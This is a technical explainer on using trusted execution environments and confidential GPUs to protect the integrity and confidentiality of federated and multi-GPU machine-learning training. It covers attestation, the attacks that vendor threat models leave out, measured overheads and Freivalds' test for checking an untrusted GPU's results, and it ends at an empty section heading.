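# Trusted execution environments for integrity of computation in distributed machine learning: guarantees and known attacks

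## What a trusted execution environment promises, and what distributed training needs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the hardware's owner and from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). The processor also signs a statement of which program it loaded there, so a remote party can check the program before sending it any data. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and cloud companies rent out machines with TEEs as "confidential computing".

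Distributed machine learning trains one model on many machines, often on data that belongs to many owners. No participant controls all of the machines, so each must trust that the others ran the agreed program and did not misuse what they saw. A trusted execution environment (TEE) replaces part of that trust with a check on the hardware. Chip makers guarantee less than the name suggests, which limits how much trust the check can replace.

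### The training setting

Suppose several hospitals want a shared diagnostic model but may not pool their patient records. Each hospital is a client, which holds data and trains on it locally. Some rent extra machines, called workers, for the heavy computation. A server program called the aggregator combines the results in a cloud that none of the hospitals owns. A machine's host is its operator together with all the software outside the TEE. Every participant has to treat the other hosts as possible attackers.

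This arrangement is a form of federated learning, a term that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google. In each round the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. The clients train it on their own data and return the changed weights, and the server averages what comes back. The averaging rule, federated averaging, is

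$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total over the $K$ clients taking part. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. Clients can take many gradient steps before they report, and this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step.

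The raw data never leaves the client, but the update carries traces of it. In a simple model that only counts words, as McMahan and colleagues point out, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. The usual way to limit such leaks is differential privacy. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give the definition: a randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

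$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the finished model looks much the same whether or not that person took part. This requires adding random noise, and accuracy tends to suffer if every client adds its own. The server can instead add noise once to the total, but then the clients have to trust the server. Adding this noise is one of the jobs that an aggregator inside a TEE can take over.

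In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues list what clients and the aggregator have to assume about each other. Clients rely on the aggregator to send safe code, admit only trustworthy clients, follow the protocol and use the model only for agreed purposes. The aggregator relies on clients to supply good data, leave the training procedure alone and protect the model. A dishonest participant could poison its data, skip the training or leave some inputs out of the average. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical run across phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, so there are many opportunities to cheat.

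### How the processor isolates a program

Three technologies dominate the literature on servers. The first was Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects an enclave, usually a small part of one application. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes SGX's aim as protecting the integrity and confidentiality of a computation on a machine where all the privileged software may be malicious. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM.

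In all three, data is unencrypted only inside the processor package, and the processor encrypts it before sending it to main memory. Encryption stops the host from reading memory but not from tampering with it. AMD (2020), in its white paper on SEV-SNP, explains that a hypervisor without the key can still overwrite encrypted memory with junk, or copy the ciphertext and restore the old copy later. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records, for each 4-kilobyte page of memory, which virtual machine owns the page and the address where it belongs. The processor blocks writes from anyone but the owner. The virtual machine must also validate each page once before using it. If the hypervisor later substitutes another page at the same address, the new page is not marked as validated, and the virtual machine receives an exception instead of false data.

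TDX achieves a similar result with the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that takes over the sensitive parts of managing virtual machines from the hypervisor. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how the module saves and clears the processor's registers whenever control passes from the protected machine to the host, so the host can't read what was in them.

| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
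|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | An enclave: part of one application | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
| Vendor components its user must trust | Intel's processor and the Intel enclaves that sign reports | AMD's processor, its built-in security processor and their firmware | Intel's processor, the TDX Module and its loaders, and the SGX enclaves that sign reports |
| Other code its user must trust | The code in the enclave | The guest operating system and everything else in the virtual machine | The guest operating system and everything else in the virtual machine |
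| Built-in keys for sealing | Yes | Yes | No |

A confidential VM is easier to use than an enclave but requires trusting more code. An ordinary training program can move into a confidential VM with few changes, whereas SGX code has no direct access to the operating system and takes effort to write. But Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, note that a typical TDX machine contains the Linux kernel and many ordinary programs and third-party libraries. SGX developers have to list every call that crosses the enclave's boundary, while TDX has no equivalent list, so its attack surface is usually larger and harder to audit. Peripheral devices start outside the protected boundary in every case, so training on GPUs needs separate protection.

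### Measurement, signing keys and sealing

As a TEE starts, the hardware or its trusted firmware computes a cryptographic hash of what it loads, called the measurement. Changing a single byte of the loaded code changes the measurement. SEV-SNP also hashes the address and type of each page, so the host cannot rearrange the same contents without changing the measurement. TDX keeps one register for the launch measurement and four more that software can extend later, typically with the firmware's configuration, the operating system, the boot settings and events after boot.

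The measurement may cover less than a user expects. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025), a review of confidential VMs in public clouds, found that the launch measurement of an SEV-SNP machine typically includes only its virtual firmware, not the operating system or the file system. Two machines running different aggregators could therefore produce the same hash. One remedy is to put hashes of the kernel, its initial file system and its command line in the firmware image, so that the launch measurement covers them. Another is to use a confidential container, whose measured settings include a list of the only application images the machine may run.

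An attestation report is signed and contains the measurement, the trusted firmware's version numbers and 64 bytes that the program inside the environment can fill freely. The signing key must be traceable to the chip maker. An AMD processor derives this key from a secret fused into the chip and the firmware's version numbers, in a way that prevents old firmware from producing a newer version's key. An intermediate AMD key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. AMD also offers cloud providers a key that belongs to the provider rather than to a single chip, which makes it easier to move workloads between machines.

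Intel's chain for TDX is longer. The TDX Module produces a report that only the same machine can check. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. Another enclave certifies that key, and an Intel certificate authenticates the certifying key. TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX. Both designs depend on keeping the signing keys secret. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, that anyone who compromises such keys can forge evidence.

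A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops. Sealing preserves the program's state by encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive, so the host can store it on an ordinary disk. The host cannot read or alter sealed data, but it can return an old copy. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes how a crash permanently destroys the state of a long training run unless it is sealed, while sealing lets the host restart the program from an earlier point.

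### One attestation exchange

*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange of this kind that Meta uses with SGX. Meta tested its system, which gathers statistics from phones rather than training models, on nearly 100 million Android devices. Birkholz and colleagues recommend adding a challenge at the start for TEEs that have no trustworthy clock. With that addition, the exchange between a hospital and the aggregator would run as follows.

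1. Before training begins, the developer publishes the aggregator's source code and the hash that a correct build should produce.
2. The hospital sends a nonce, which is an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
3. The aggregator, inside its TEE, creates a fresh key pair for a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. It asks the hardware for a report that includes a hash of its public key and the nonce.
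4. The hospital follows the certificates from the report's signature up to the chip maker's root key, and rejects the report if the firmware version has known flaws.
5. It compares the measurement in the report with the published hash, and checks that the nonce and the public key match.
6. If any check fails, the hospital stops. Otherwise both sides derive the shared secret and the hospital sends its update, encrypted so that only the program in the TEE can read it.

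The report has to include the public key. Otherwise, the host could forward a genuine report and substitute its own key.

Many clients will not carry out these checks themselves. They can delegate them to a verifier, which appraises the report and returns a verdict, but they must then trust the verifier too. If the aggregator also needs assurance about the clients, both sides can attest. This creates a circular dependency, because the aggregator's expected hash would depend on the clients' hashes, and theirs on the aggregator's. Guo and colleagues put each machine's report inside the certificate the machine presents when opening an encrypted connection, and they avoid the circular dependency by leaving the clients' checking rules out of the clients' own measurements. Their prototype lost about five per cent of its training throughput on a small image-recognition task, a result they call preliminary.

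### Four properties that are easily confused

Confidentiality means that the host cannot read the program's data. Vendors promise this for data in memory and in the processor's registers, but they do not promise to hide where in memory the program reads and writes or how long it takes, and attackers can learn a good deal from both. Confidentiality also does not restrict what the program publishes, so a trained model may still reveal information about the people in its training data unless the program adds noise.

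Integrity of execution means that the host cannot change what the program computes. AMD's SEV-SNP requires that a virtual machine reading its private memory either see the value it last wrote there or receive an exception. Intel designed TDX to ensure that an interrupted program resumes at the expected instruction and in the expected state. Guo and colleagues argue that integrity survives side channels, which leak information indirectly through timing and memory access. This is true when the leak exposes only data, but not when it exposes a key. Kisand and Randmets cite an attack on SGX in which the loss of internal keys could undo every guarantee the enclave offers.

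Freshness means that data read back is the latest version, not an older valid one. SEV-SNP offers freshness for a running virtual machine's memory against a malicious hypervisor, even when pages are swapped to disk and back. Early SGX processors detected replayed memory even if the attacker had physical access, but newer Intel processors with large encrypted memories do not. Sealed data has no built-in freshness guarantee. A nonce shows that the hardware signed a report recently, but the measurement in the report may date from a launch weeks earlier.

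Availability means that the program gets to run at all, and no vendor promises it. The hypervisor must always be able to take back the machine, because otherwise one tenant could block all the others. A hostile host can therefore pause a TEE, starve it of resources or switch it off.

### What "this program ran" leaves open

A matching hash shows that a particular program started in a genuine TEE, but not that the program is correct. Avent and colleagues point out that attestation typically proves only which binary is running, so the system's designer has to show separately that the binary has the desired properties, for instance by letting outsiders rebuild it from open source code. The same gap exists in the vendors' own components. Intel publishes the source of the TDX Module, but users have to trust that the version it signs matches the one they reviewed. At Meta, Srinivas and colleagues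 kept the audited code small by limiting the enclave to summing reports, dropping results from too few people and adding noise.

A TEE does not guarantee that its inputs are honest. An attested aggregator will average a poisoned update just as it would a good one. Running the clients in TEEs as well ensures that they follow the training procedure, but their data still comes from outside. Guo and colleagues have each client commit to its dataset in advance by publishing a hash, which the TEE checks as it reads the data. This prevents a client from adjusting its data in response to what it sees during training and leaves a record for auditors, but it does not stop the client from committing to bad data. The host can also interfere with inputs, and Cheng and colleagues include the source of randomness and the clock among the things it may manipulate. If an aggregator drew its privacy noise from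 a source the host controlled, the host might be able to subtract that noise.

The host also carries all the network traffic, so it can decide which inputs arrive. For example, if three hospitals have 100, 100 and 800 scans, and updates are weighted by number of scans, the third hospital should have a weight of 0.8. But if the host discards that hospital's messages, the aggregator gives the other two a weight of 0.5 each, while still running exactly as written and producing the same measurement. Such omissions are hard to notice in federated systems because these systems are designed to tolerate missing clients. In training across phones, five per cent or more may drop out of a round for ordinary reasons, and servers often stop waiting for the slowest. Detecting a deliberate omission requires something beyond attestation, such as a minimum number of clients or a list of participants that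 the clients themselves can check.

### The threat model and its exclusions

Eisoldt and colleagues set out the assumptions that most work on TEEs shares. The attacker is the cloud provider or someone who has taken over its systems, and has full control of the hypervisor, the host operating system and all other software outside the TEE. The attacker wants to read the protected data or alter the computation. This work also assumes that the hardware, firmware and cryptography work as designed and that the program inside the TEE has no exploitable bugs. It excludes side channels and attacks on availability.

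Vendors' documents differ on which attacks they cover. AMD offers optional defences against some side channels but relies on programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't reveal secrets. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues include attackers who probe the memory bus in the threat model but note that the design has no defence against someone who physically rolls memory back to an earlier state.

Physical access is the most disputed exclusion. In its 2020 white paper, AMD covered attackers who remove memory chips and analyse them offline, but excluded those who tamper with the memory bus of a running machine, reasoning that such attacks are very complex and need considerable resources. Researchers have since carried them out with inexpensive hardware, but the vendors have not changed their position. Intel (2025) stated that its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no integrity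 or replay protection against physical attackers, and that it would not issue a vulnerability notice. Intel applied the same exclusion to an attack on newer memory in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, and AMD declined to offer a fix for another attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* bulletin, citing its published threat model. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

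The vendors describe their documents correctly, but Schneier is right that many buyers think they are getting something different. How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. At a large cloud provider, a physical attack probably requires an insider with access to the server. In distributed training, the host may be another participant, who keeps the computer in its own building and has as much time as it likes to attack it. Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to learn how well its platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners can identify the machines they control by their platform certificates. This gives a client some grounds for confidence, but the client must again trust the machine's owner.

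Cloud customers face a related problem even if nobody tampers with the hardware. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major providers keep control of critical parts of the software customers must trust, and that some intervene in the attestation process. A hospital that relies on the provider's verification of an attestation report is trusting the party that the threat model treats as the attacker.

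## Training one model across several confidential GPUs

Most of the arithmetic in training runs on GPUs, which a confidential VM does not protect by default. They connect to the processor over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, and the host can watch or alter the data that crosses it. NVIDIA began extending the protected area to the GPU with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. GPUs that train a model together also exchange gradients, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between GPUs. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, and NVIDIA added encryption for it in the next generation, Blackwell.

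### How a GPU joins a confidential VM

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the mechanism. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of the rest. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted encryption calls from its closed-source software and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested one H100 at a time, attached to a confidential VM on an AMD server.

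1. Code fixed in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next, so altered firmware does not run.
2. The GPU closes itself off from the host. It sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and hides most of its control registers. When the researchers read through the whole register window, 99.78 per cent of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values whose meaning NVIDIA has not published.
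3. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 session keys, with separate keys for different channels and directions.
4. The GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA fuses a unique device key into each chip at the factory. The GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which the device key certifies. It uses the attestation key to sign a report with 64 measurement records.
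5. A verifier in the VM follows the certificates up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them are revoked. It then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a GPU started in developer mode is already marked as ready. This mode also re-enables performance counters that could leak information about the computation. The GPU then fails attestation, so users can detect the problem by checking the attestation report, but not by looking only at the ready flag.

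The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, not the training program. A hospital sending data to such a machine therefore also needs the confidential VM's report, which identifies the program controlling the GPU. The hospital also relies on that program to have checked the GPU properly. Anyone who can forge the VM's report can bypass the GPU check too, as TEE.fail demonstrated in 2025.

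### What the encryption covers

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly. The sender encrypts each message and leaves it in a staging buffer, a stretch of shared memory that the host can also read and write. The receiver collects it from there. Both sides use AES-GCM, a method that combines encryption with an integrity check. Given a key $K$, a message made up of blocks $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ and a number $IV$ that must never repeat under the same key, the sender computes

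$$C_i = P_i \oplus E_K(IV \,\|\, i+1), \qquad T = \mathrm{GHASH}_H(A, C) \oplus E_K(IV \,\|\, 1)$$

Here $E_K$ is the AES cipher, $\oplus$ is bitwise exclusive-or, $A$ is any unencrypted header, and $T$ is the authentication tag. GHASH is a checksum that depends on a secret value $H$ derived from the key. The receiver computes a tag from the ciphertext it received and accepts the message only if that tag matches the one sent with the message.

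Encryption alone would not protect the messages from tampering, because if the host flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted message. A host that knew how a gradient was laid out in memory could flip the sign of every number and reverse the direction of training without reading any of them. The receiver detects such changes by checking the tag. To stop replays, each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it as the $IV$, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. If the host resends an old message, the receiver's count has advanced and the tag no longer matches.

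Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and found uneven protection. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves their headers in plaintext. The headers include pointers to the next command, so a hostile host could make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands. The signals that confirm the erasure of GPU memory are unprotected because the engine that sends them can decrypt but not encrypt. On one channel, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing leaked information about transfer size. Integrity of execution includes the order in which a GPU carries out its commands, and these gaps leave that order incompletely protected, although the researchers did not show that anyone could use them to corrupt a training run.

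The researchers could not inspect the path that matters most for training, which runs through CUDA, the software layer that programs use to access NVIDIA's GPUs. This path carries the training data, the model's weights and the code that the GPU runs. NVIDIA keeps the source code of the CUDA runtime and its user-level driver closed, so the researchers could see which keys the software fetched but not how it used them. They listed the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown and could only describe what a sound design would have to encrypt. They reported all their security findings to NVIDIA's product security team.

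### Ring all-reduce with three GPUs

In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The copies stay identical only if all GPUs apply the same combined gradient, so the GPUs must add up their gradients in every iteration. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how encryption fits into ring all-reduce, the default method for adding up gradients in NVIDIA's communication library.

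With three GPUs, each GPU cuts its gradient into three chunks. GPU 0 starts with $a_0, b_0, c_0$, GPU 1 with $a_1, b_1, c_1$ and GPU 2 with $a_2, b_2, c_2$. They pass chunks around a ring until every GPU holds the complete sums $A = a_0+a_1+a_2$, $B = b_0+b_1+b_2$ and $C = c_0+c_1+c_2$.

| Step | GPU 0 sends to GPU 1 | GPU 1 sends to GPU 2 | GPU 2 sends to GPU 0 | After checking and decrypting, the receiver |
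|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter-reduce 1 | $a_0$ | $b_1$ | $c_2$ | adds its own chunk |
| Scatter-reduce 2 | $c_0+c_2$ | $a_0+a_1$ | $b_1+b_2$ | adds its own chunk, which completes the sum |
| All-gather 1 | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ | stores the sum |
| All-gather 2 | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | stores the sum |

In each of the twelve transfers, the sender encrypts the chunk and computes a tag before the data leaves its chip package. The receiver checks the tag and decrypts the chunk. A GPU that only passes on a finished sum, as GPU 0 does with $A$ in the last step, still has to decrypt and re-encrypt it, because each pair of neighbours shares its own key.

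With $n$ GPUs, the all-reduce takes $2(n-1)$ steps. In each step every GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another, so each GPU performs $4(n-1)$ cryptographic operations, or 8 with three GPUs and 28 with eight. PyTorch, the software Lee and colleagues used, also splits the gradient into batches and starts a separate all-reduce for each, so that it can send some results while still computing others. GPT-2-XL, the largest model they tested, needs 142 all-reduces per iteration. On four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs $4 \times 142 \times 3 = 1{,}704$ operations per iteration.

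### What a tag can detect

If a tag fails verification, the bytes received are not the message that a key holder produced for that place in the sequence. The failure does not show whether the host altered or replayed the message or a hardware fault corrupted it. The receiver rejects the chunk and raises an error, so a host that keeps tampering can halt the training but cannot change what the model learns. If the host withholds a message, the receiver has no tag to check, and the GPUs in the ring wait for it.

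A valid tag does not prove that the gradient is correct. Suppose the three GPUs' correct values for one entry of chunk $a$ are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. An attacker who controls GPU 1 makes it add −3.0 instead of 0.3. GPU 1 then sends −2.8 to GPU 2 with a valid tag, GPU 2 adds 0.1, and all three GPUs finish with −2.7 even though every check passes. GPU 2 receives only a partial sum, so it cannot check what GPU 1 contributed.

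The tags also protect data only within each hop between GPUs. In the last step, a compromised GPU 0 could send GPU 1 a false value of $A$ with a valid tag, and GPU 1 would continue training with different weights from the other two. Comparing hashes of the final sums would expose that mismatch, but not a false gradient that all three share.

A GPU that passes attestation can still produce a wrong gradient, because an attacker may exploit a bug in the approved program after launch or the chip may miscalculate. Detecting the error requires checking the arithmetic itself. An enclave also needs this check when it sends work to an unprotected GPU.

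### Which GPUs encrypt NVLink and memory

Published accounts differ on how NVLink traffic is protected, partly because NVIDIA changed its approach. NVIDIA documents a design in which the GPU's copy engines, the units that move data in and out of its memory, encrypt everything that crosses NVLink. Because this slows the traffic, the company introduced a mode called Protected PCIe for Hopper systems with eight GPUs. This mode treats NVLink as trusted and sends data over it in plaintext, so the transfers in the table above would have no encryption or authentication tag. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a physical attacker could compromise this data, though equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary.

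Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM, according to an August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur. NVIDIA's software did not support this yet. Its release notes from the same month limited the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, to one GPU per VM. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container platform now list the B200 with several GPUs. In the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

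| | H100, one GPU per VM | H100, eight GPUs (Protected PCIe) | B200, up to eight GPUs | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, one GPU per VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between VM and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | None | Plaintext | Encrypted | None |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Plaintext | Documents unclear | Encrypted |

Whether a GPU's memory is encrypted depends on where the memory sits. The H100's memory shares a package with the processor, and NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted because ordinary probing equipment cannot reach it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to read the memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips and, according to NVIDIA's release notes, encrypts the traffic to them. The notes mention no such feature for the B200. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking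 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted in the B200's memory, but they measured speed and did not test any security property. It is safer to assume that the B200 relies on its packaging for protection, as the H100 does.

### What confidential training costs

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput when running language models on a single confidential H100 GPU. Inference on one GPU involves no exchange of gradients, so these figures are a poor guide to the slowdown in distributed training. The two studies that measured training on several GPUs reached very different results.

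Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, compared data-parallel training with and without protection on six models. On four GPUs, the average iteration took 8.68 times as long with protection. ResNet-50, a small image classifier, took 3.29 times as long, and GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long. The average is probably geometric, because the smallest slowdown was 3.29 and two were above 41, so an ordinary mean would be at least 16. On eight GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long with protection.

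Much of this overhead came from the number of messages. PyTorch's default setting produced all-reduces of about 44 megabytes. When the researchers raised the size to about 430 megabytes, GPT-2-XL needed 9 all-reduces per iteration instead of about 145, and the overhead of encryption and authentication fell by 90 per cent. However, communication overlapped less with computation. With this change, training took 1.62 times as long as the unprotected baseline on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. Sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the model, lost 21 per cent of its performance on two GPUs.

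Lee and colleagues emulated the link encryption in these experiments because NVIDIA had not released a driver for confidential training on several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption and authentication routines and ran them on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. When they validated the routines against a real confidential H100, training times agreed to within 16 per cent for the image models and 1.3 per cent on average for the language models. This validation used a single GPU, which sends nothing over NVLink, so it supports their estimate of the overhead between processor and GPU but does not test the overhead between GPUs, which produced nearly all of the slowdown.

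Asad and Grunseid used real encrypted links in a single server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same GPUs and disks. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and therefore has an interest in showing low overhead.

| Training run on eight B200s | Time per step without protection | Time per step with protection | Increase |
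|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The headline range of 10 to 13 per cent leaves out the 8-bit run. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted communication between GPUs, since the computation ran at normal speed. In a separate test, all-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They report this as a loss of 10 per cent, but it is about 16 per cent. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. They report no repeat runs for training, although they repeated their main inference test five times.

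Hardware explains a large part of the gap between the studies. According to the forum thread, Blackwell's NVLink has dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt at close to full speed, whereas the emulation did this in software. The emulation also seems to have had a high fixed overhead per operation. Going from two GPUs to four should increase the bytes each GPU encrypts by only half, because the chunks get smaller, yet the measured overhead tripled. And an all-reduce of 123 megabytes took only 8 per cent longer than one of 44 megabytes.

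The workloads also differed. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL with one example per GPU at a time, which leaves little computation between exchanges, while the 41-billion-parameter model did far more computation per step. Asad and Grunseid also split each model across the GPUs, by dividing either its layers' calculations or its experts, and did not test the data-parallel scheme that Lee and colleagues studied. The 2026 figures are the better guide to the overhead a Blackwell user will see, but they were measured on one server by an interested party. The 2025 figures show how large the overhead of software encryption can become, but they do not describe the Hopper systems that NVIDIA shipped, which leave NVLink unencrypted.

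### Training across several hosts

Large training runs need more than eight GPUs, and neither study measured jobs that span several servers. In such a job, each server runs its own confidential VM, and the VMs have to attest to each other before they exchange gradients.

Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the processor. NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. A gradient must instead travel from the GPU to its confidential VM, across the network to the other VM, and then to the other GPU, encrypted at every step. Lee and colleagues expect the processor's encryption speed to become the main bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU's link to the VM uses only about one processor core for encryption and reaches about 10 gigabytes per second, though they measured 3.5 in another test.

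The 16-bit gradients of a 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 gigabytes, or about 10 gigabytes for each of a server's eight GPUs. If two such servers trained copies of the model in parallel, each GPU would have to send and receive about 10 gigabytes per step. This would take roughly one to three seconds in each direction, compared with 15.8 seconds for a whole step on one server. Some of the transfer could overlap with computation, but encrypting the network traffic would add to the transfer time.

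Newer hardware may make staging buffers unnecessary. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential VM admit a device into its protected area and give it direct access to private memory, while a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link. If the network card and the GPU both supported this, they could again transfer data directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors. However, Gu and colleagues found that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers, and that Linux gained initial support for the link encryption only in February 2026. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also warned that an attacker with access to an IDE link might get a receiver to accept stale or corrupted data. Manufacturers have to apply a correction to the standard to fix this.

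NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes a larger protected domain, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which includes 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Gradients could pass among the 72 GPUs without crossing an ordinary network, but a job that fills several racks would still have to send them over one.

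## Checking an untrusted accelerator's arithmetic from an enclave

Many GPUs in use, such as NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090, have no confidential mode, and Ge, Qu and colleagues expect operators to replace them slowly (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026). The owner of an older GPU can run a small trusted program in the CPU's TEE, let the GPU do the heavy arithmetic and have the trusted program check the answers. This helps only if checking takes much less work than computing, as it does for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network.

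*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) introduced this approach for neural networks. The Slalom system handles inference (running a trained model). An SGX enclave has a GPU in the same machine compute each layer's matrix product, then checks the result. The enclave applies the layer's non-linear function itself before moving on to the next layer.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose the enclave sends the GPU two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, and the GPU returns a matrix $C$ that should equal $AB$. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for this equality in 1977. The enclave draws a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which always match if $C$ is correct.

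The enclave multiplies $B$ by $r$ first, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. The test takes $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing $AB$ the ordinary way takes $n^3$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

For a small example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

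and suppose the GPU returns 51 in place of 50. With $r = (1,1)$, the enclave finds $Br = (11, 15)$ and $A(Br) = (41, 93)$, but $Cr = (41, 94)$, so it rejects the answer. With $r = (1,0)$, both sides equal $(19, 43)$ and the false answer passes. The error is in the second column, and the zero in $r$ removes that column from the comparison.

The same observation gives a general error bound. Let $D = C - AB$. A false answer passes only if $Dr = 0$. If $D$ has a non-zero entry in column $j$, then for any choice of the other entries of $r$, at most one value of $r_j$ makes that row of $Dr$ equal zero. If the enclave draws each entry uniformly from a set $S$, a false answer passes with probability at most $1/|S|$. Repeating the test $k$ times with fresh vectors lowers this to $1/|S|^k$. With entries of only 0 and 1, a false answer has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests. Slalom draws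 entries from about a million values and tests each layer twice, so a false result for a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

This holds only if the attacker doesn't know $r$ when the GPU returns its answer. An attacker who knew that $r$ was $(1,0)$ could change the second column without being detected. The design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the returned matrix before drawing $r$. Slalom can reuse one secret vector for many products, which saves computation but raises the bound in proportion to the number of checks.

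Checking a matrix product saves less time than expected from the number of multiplications, probably because the processor still has to load whole matrices from memory. In Slalom's enclave, checking a product of matrices with up to 2,048 rows was only 4 to 8 times faster than computing it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that ten repetitions of the check, run one after another, added 3 to 12 per cent to the time of a product even for matrices with 16,384 rows or more, compared with about 0.2 per cent expected from the multiplication count.

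### Whole numbers and blinding

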